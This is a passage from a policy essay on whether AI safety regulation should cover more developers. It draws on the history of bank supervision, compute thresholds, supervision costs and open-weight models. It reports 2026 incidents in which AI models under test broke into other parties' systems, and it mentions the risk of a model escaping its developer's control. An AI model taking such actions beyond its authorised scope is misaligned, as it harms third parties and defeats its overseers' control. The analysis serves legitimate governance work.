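One reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these tests did reach the real world, though by accident. A second reply, which seems stronger, is that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as its use (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). Pistillo similarly separated the question of internal models from the duties that companies have before releasing a model the Act covers. The second reply works for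 a model that Anthropic later sold in the EU, but much less well for the internal research model if Anthropic never releases it, even though that model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and made the same kind of mistake.

### Covered by a law, but not examined

All four companies were themselves covered by regulation, since they train models large enough to trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties. But the activity may not have been covered, if the research exemption applies. That would resemble the conduits, where regulators covered the bank but not the vehicle in which the risk was growing.

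Weak rules are at least as good an explanation. The EU AI Act imposes a broad duty to reduce systemic risk, but it does not specify how to isolate a dangerous test or check that the isolation works. California's reporting duty would probably not have applied to Anthropic's incidents, because the company reported no injuries and found no attempt to deceive its staff, and damage on the scale of $1 billion is very unlikely.

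There is little evidence for the third answer, that a supervisor had the power and information to act but did not. OpenAI's incident and all of Anthropic's took place before 2 August, while the Commission still had no power to compel anything. Officials also had no information that the companies lacked. Anthropic itself did not find the January incident until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that had internet access.

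For the previous year, the companies had legal duties that no official could enforce. The AIG and Bear Stearns cases were worse in one respect, because foreign regulators had relied on supervision that barely existed. But the cases are similar enough that a list of covered companies is a poor guide to how closely anyone is watching them. The AI Office now has enforcement powers and has already asked questions, so it will be easier to blame if another incident like these occurs in 2027.

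### Failures that nobody has looked for

All the known incidents come from large developers, but that is partly because they run more tests and keep better records. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for others like it and had a model review 9.2 million of them. A company that keeps few logs could have had the same failure without knowing, and even if it knew, it might have no legal duty to tell anyone.

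Large companies are also more likely to find problems because they run more tests. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500. If each run carries the same independent risk, a developer that runs 1,000 such tests has about a 4% chance of seeing at least one incident. The rate elsewhere could be much higher or lower, since these incidents depended on one partner's mistake.

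Smaller developers may really have had fewer incidents, because only a capable model can spend a day breaking into someone else's systems. But that limit does not last long. Anthropic's earliest incident involved a version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. If downloadable models trail the leading ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI estimates, anyone could download a model with roughly the same hacking ability by the end of summer 2026 and run it without the monitoring Anthropic has since added.

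## Whether covering more AI developers would reduce catastrophic risk

Extending safety rules beyond the large developers looks sensible if anyone can download a model that hacks as well as the best models did six months earlier. One reason to hesitate is that bank supervisors before 2008 did so little with the firms they already covered.

The perimeter explanation of 2008 predicts that an AI catastrophe will come from someone officials had no authority to question, either a developer below the legal thresholds or a person who modified a downloaded model. On that view, the remedy is to cover more developers. The supervision explanation predicts that the catastrophe will come from a large covered company whose reports to officials contained a warning, so the remedy is to have examiners who read such reports closely and can order changes.

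A catastrophe caused by weak rules would happen at a company that had complied with all of them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The claim is too strong for Europe, where the AI Act includes a broad duty to reduce systemic risk, but it is fair for the American state laws, which mostly require companies to publish and follow frameworks they write themselves.

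### When extension reduces risk

Let A be the yearly risk of catastrophe from covered developers, B the risk from uncovered ones, and e the share of A that supervision removes. Small risks roughly add up, so the remaining risk is (1−e)A + B. Extending the rules to all developers changes this to (1−f)(A+B), where f is the share that supervisors remove once they have more firms to watch. Extension therefore reduces risk only if f(A+B) is greater than eA.

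The table gives four illustrations in invented units of risk.

| Situation | A | B | e | f | Risk left without extension | Risk left with extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most risk outside, good supervision | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Most risk inside, poor supervision | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| The same, with supervisors spread thinner | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
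| Good supervision, but strict rules push 40% of A outside | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

When most of the risk is inside and supervision is poor, extending coverage barely reduces the risk. Raising e from 0.1 to 0.5 without covering anyone new would cut it from 9.1 to 5.5. In the last row, 3.6 of the 9 units move outside before any extension, so supervisors halve only the remaining 5.4 and cannot reduce the other 4.6.

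If supervisors remain equally effective, extending regulation to more developers removes eB units of risk. With B = 1, that is 0.1 units when e is 0.1 and 0.5 units when e is 0.5. If strict rules have also pushed business to unregulated developers, as Goodhart predicted for banks, extending regulation removes 2.3 units. Covering more developers therefore reduces risk more when supervision is effective.

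The formula also shows how much less effective supervisors could become before extending coverage stopped reducing total risk. With A = 4 and B = 6, the share of risk they remove could fall from half to just over a fifth, and extending coverage would still help. With A = 9 and B = 1, a fall from half to 45% would cancel the benefit.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, and they probably differ by type of danger. Only a few companies have the most capable models, so most of the risk that such a model escapes its developer's control is in A. The risk that someone uses a model to attack computer networks or make a weapon moves into B as downloadable models improve. People may disagree about how many developers to cover because they disagree about which of these dangers is greater.

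The risks from covered and uncovered models are also connected. If a covered developer's model is stolen, it becomes an uncovered model, so an examiner who makes the developer improve its security reduces both risks.

### Choosing developers by computation or by spending

Most current Western rules select developers by the amount of computation used in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended this as an "initial filter". A company can estimate the amount before training starts, and the data centre's owner can confirm it without seeing the model. But the amount of computation is a crude guide to danger. More computation tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, though none of these links is perfect.

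Heim and Koessler wanted officials to choose which models to examine by how much computation went into training them, and to base most safeguards on tests of each model. By contrast, bank regulators before 2008 set capital requirements directly from credit ratings, so if a rating was wrong, the bank was required to hold the wrong amount of capital.

A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time without anyone deciding that it should. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26-operation training run at about $70 million, and cited an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $7 million seven years later. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so the threshold can miss dangerous models while covering harmless ones.

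Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini as an example of a model that such a threshold would miss. Released in 2024, o1-mini is a small model that reasons at length before answering. It outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could also hide much of their work from oversight if they were allowed to leave abandoned branches of training out of their count of computation.

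Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. They estimated that five to ten American firms were at the frontier. A covered company would be responsible for risks that rules about models can miss, such as sabotage by an employee or theft of a valuable algorithm by a foreign government. A supervisor could also ask about models the company never sells. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid coverage, but banking law already has tests for common control, and attempts would be easy to spot among so few frontier firms.

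They favored covering few companies partly because qualified officials are scarce. Covering many, they argued, would divert regulators from the most serious risks, which in the notation above means that f would be lower than e. Caputo (2025) argued that governments could concentrate on a few large companies because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, needed resources that officials could track. If developers can make progress in other ways, more of them may reach the frontier, and the narrow focus might not last.

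### What close supervision would involve

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposed something close to bank supervision. A law would forbid companies to train models above some threshold unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, attend meetings and interview staff. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills would start with the developers of the most capable systems. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, because supervision gives officials so much discretion.

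This kind of oversight is expensive. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, notes that only finance and nuclear power have it in full. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The essay counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier, few enough to supervise in a similar way, and suggests lighter tiers of oversight if the number grows.

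*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, twenty examiners for each of five companies would cost $100 million a year, and the same staffing at fifty companies would cost $1 billion. Large developers could fund this through a levy, but hiring a thousand such people would be much harder. A hundred examiners spread evenly across all fifty companies would leave two for each.

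Deadlines could make the dilution worse. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose CAISI can finish ten evaluations on time. If wider coverage raises the number of models submitted from ten to forty, thirty can be released without a finished evaluation, and the benefit depends on which ten CAISI chose.

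Lighter tiers would require fewer staff, but they can delay stricter supervision of a fast-growing firm, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. *When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls this a hidden grace period. An AI developer could move up a tier with a single training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would reduce the delay because it counts planned spending as well as past spending.

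Some companies have voluntarily offered outsiders more access. Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, citing bank supervision as a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) replied that the plan lacks three things a bank supervisor has: pay that the bank does not control, a known series of escalating steps, and the power to order a stop. Access helps an evaluator obtain information and recognise a risk, but without power over the company, it does not help with the steps at which supervision of Washington Mutual most clearly broke down.

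Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for binding technical tests like those for aircraft. Such tests could make it harder for a company to ignore an evaluator's findings. They would also favor a company that can afford them over its smaller rivals, so his support is not strong evidence about where the threshold should be.

### Reaching open-weight models and smaller developers

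Thomas proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. Google and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of its AI subsidiary, have backed versions of the idea. Thomas's version would cover leading American developers directly and reach other models through the businesses that use them. A company could deploy only open-weight models listed on a register of tested models, and would have to attest that it had not weakened their safeguards. The government would pay for the tests.

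Thomas conceded that a determined individual could still get hold of an unregistered model. He expected the rules to work better for businesses, which account for most of the use and, in his view, much of the risk. That may be true of accidents, but it is less convincing for deliberate attacks, because people who would use a model as a weapon are the least likely to check whether it is registered.

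Heim and Koessler supported another indirect method, requiring the largest computing providers to check who their customers are. Bank supervisors could have done the same with conduits and Archegos by questioning the banks that guaranteed or financed them. This approach lets officials oversee more firms indirectly, without having to examine hundreds of new ones, but a small enough model will run on hardware that no large provider controls.

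Supervision will probably remove a smaller share of the risk from hard-to-reach developers than from large companies. Suppose the risk from large companies (A) is 9 units, and extending the rules lowers the share of A that supervisors remove from 50% to 45%, while removing 20% of the risk from hard-to-reach developers (B). The remaining risk from large companies rises by 0.45 units. If B is 1 unit, extension removes only 0.2 units of it, so total risk rises. If B is 4 units, extension removes 0.8, so total risk falls. Even weak control over smaller developers can therefore be worthwhile if they account for enough of the risk.

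Officials could also ask smaller developers to register and to report serious incidents, without examining those developers. This would remove little risk directly, but it would take few staff and help officials estimate how large B is. The known incidents come from large developers, partly because those companies look for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons, and wrote that they had no very good answer to this problem. Strict controls on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They were more confident about protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. Such protection would reduce the damage from both covered and uncovered developers.

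### False assurance and concentrated power

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, warned that rules premised on comprehensive control would produce "the illusion of safety without substance". In banking, Barth and colleagues argued that investors monitor a firm less if they think an official is watching it. Businesses might likewise give a registered AI model access to systems they would otherwise have kept closed. If A = 9, B = 1 and supervision removes a tenth of the risk, a rise of just over 1% in underlying risk would cancel the benefit of extending supervision to more developers.

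Supervision that concentrates on paperwork could have the same effect. Comati, in *Anatomy of a Supervisory Failure*, wrote that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors policed process rather than risk. An AI supervisor could similarly confirm that a company had followed its own safety framework without asking whether its models were dangerous. Disclosure laws make this mistake easy because they mainly give officials the framework to check.

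Close supervision also gives officials considerable power. An agency that can delay a model's release could threaten to do so for political purposes, and Wills listed arbitrary decisions among the risks of his proposal. He also warned that supervisors might defer to companies that pay much better than the government, take on problems unrelated to catastrophe, and attract hackers looking for the companies' secrets.

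Handing the work to an industry body creates other problems. Such bodies already have critics in finance, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) quoted a description of them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board. He would also have a government agency set the membership threshold, since the large developers would have an incentive to set it in their own favor.

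The worry about market power favours covering fewer companies, because fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small ones. The worry about government power is harder to resolve, because covering only a few companies leaves small developers alone but gives the state its closest control over the companies with the most powerful systems. A right of appeal and published reasons for each order would do more to limit the state's power than changing the threshold for coverage.

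### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A handful of companies do most frontier training, whereas the risks of 2007 were spread across banks, conduits, insurers, funds and mortgage lenders in many countries. This favours supervising the leading AI companies closely over regulating more developers, because a few examiners could cover most of the risk from the newest capabilities. The advantage is temporary for any given capability, since downloadable models catch up with the leading ones within months.

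AI developers may also find it easier than banks to leave a regulator's reach. Koonin argued that bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad or release its models openly. He probably overstates how easy this is, since large data centres are hard to move, and in June the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But where companies can leave, strict rules in one country push risk beyond the reach of those rules, as in the last row of the table. That makes a wide perimeter more valuable, though much of it would have to come from agreements with other countries. Koonin doubted that such agreements would hold, but still saw merit in examiners for the companies a regulator can reach.

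Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas bank regulators could have raised the capital charge on conduit guarantees at any time, including guarantees the banks had already given. An AI supervisor's best chance to act therefore comes before release. As Rosenbacke and colleagues observed, once weights are public there is no company for a supervisor to work inside. This favours covering any developer, large or small, that is about to release weights with dangerous capabilities, but gives much less reason to supervise everyone who downloads them.

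In finance, governments could also make up for poor supervision with money, for example by lending to a bank in a run or by guaranteeing deposits, as the US government did after Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too slowly. An engineered pandemic has no such remedy, although vaccines might limit the damage. Covering more AI developers without supervising them well would therefore achieve less than it might have in finance, and slow supervision would do more harm.

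The lack of a remedy also makes it more important to cover each dangerous developer outside the rules. Bernanke thought that the failures of smaller, less connected firms had done little harm to the financial system. Small size is less reassuring in an AI developer, because the harm depends on what its model can do. This is a reason to cover small developers too once they have models that could cause a catastrophe.

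AI supervisors also lack an agreed way to measure risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. Bank supervisors had accepted measures, but these were badly wrong about super-senior slices. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low-risk, and warns that AI supervisors could make similar classification errors.

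Without good measures, there is a case for working closely with a few developers before imposing one test on many. If everyone relies on the same test, they can all miss the same risks, as banks did when they relied on credit ratings. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* also concludes that uncertainty favours flexible supervision over fixed rules. But an examiner without an accepted measure has little evidence to cite when a company disagrees. A law could help by requiring the company to show that a dangerous activity is safe enough, rather than requiring the examiner to show that it isn't.

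Several developers can also make the same mistake at once. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes managing risks that build up across AI developers with the kind of stress tests and buffers that bank regulators introduced after 2008. Bank supervisors also began examining one subject at many banks at the same time. An AI supervisor could examine test environments across developers in the same way, since the break-ins of 2026 involved models from more than one company. It would need authority over all the leading developers to do this, but not over every small one.
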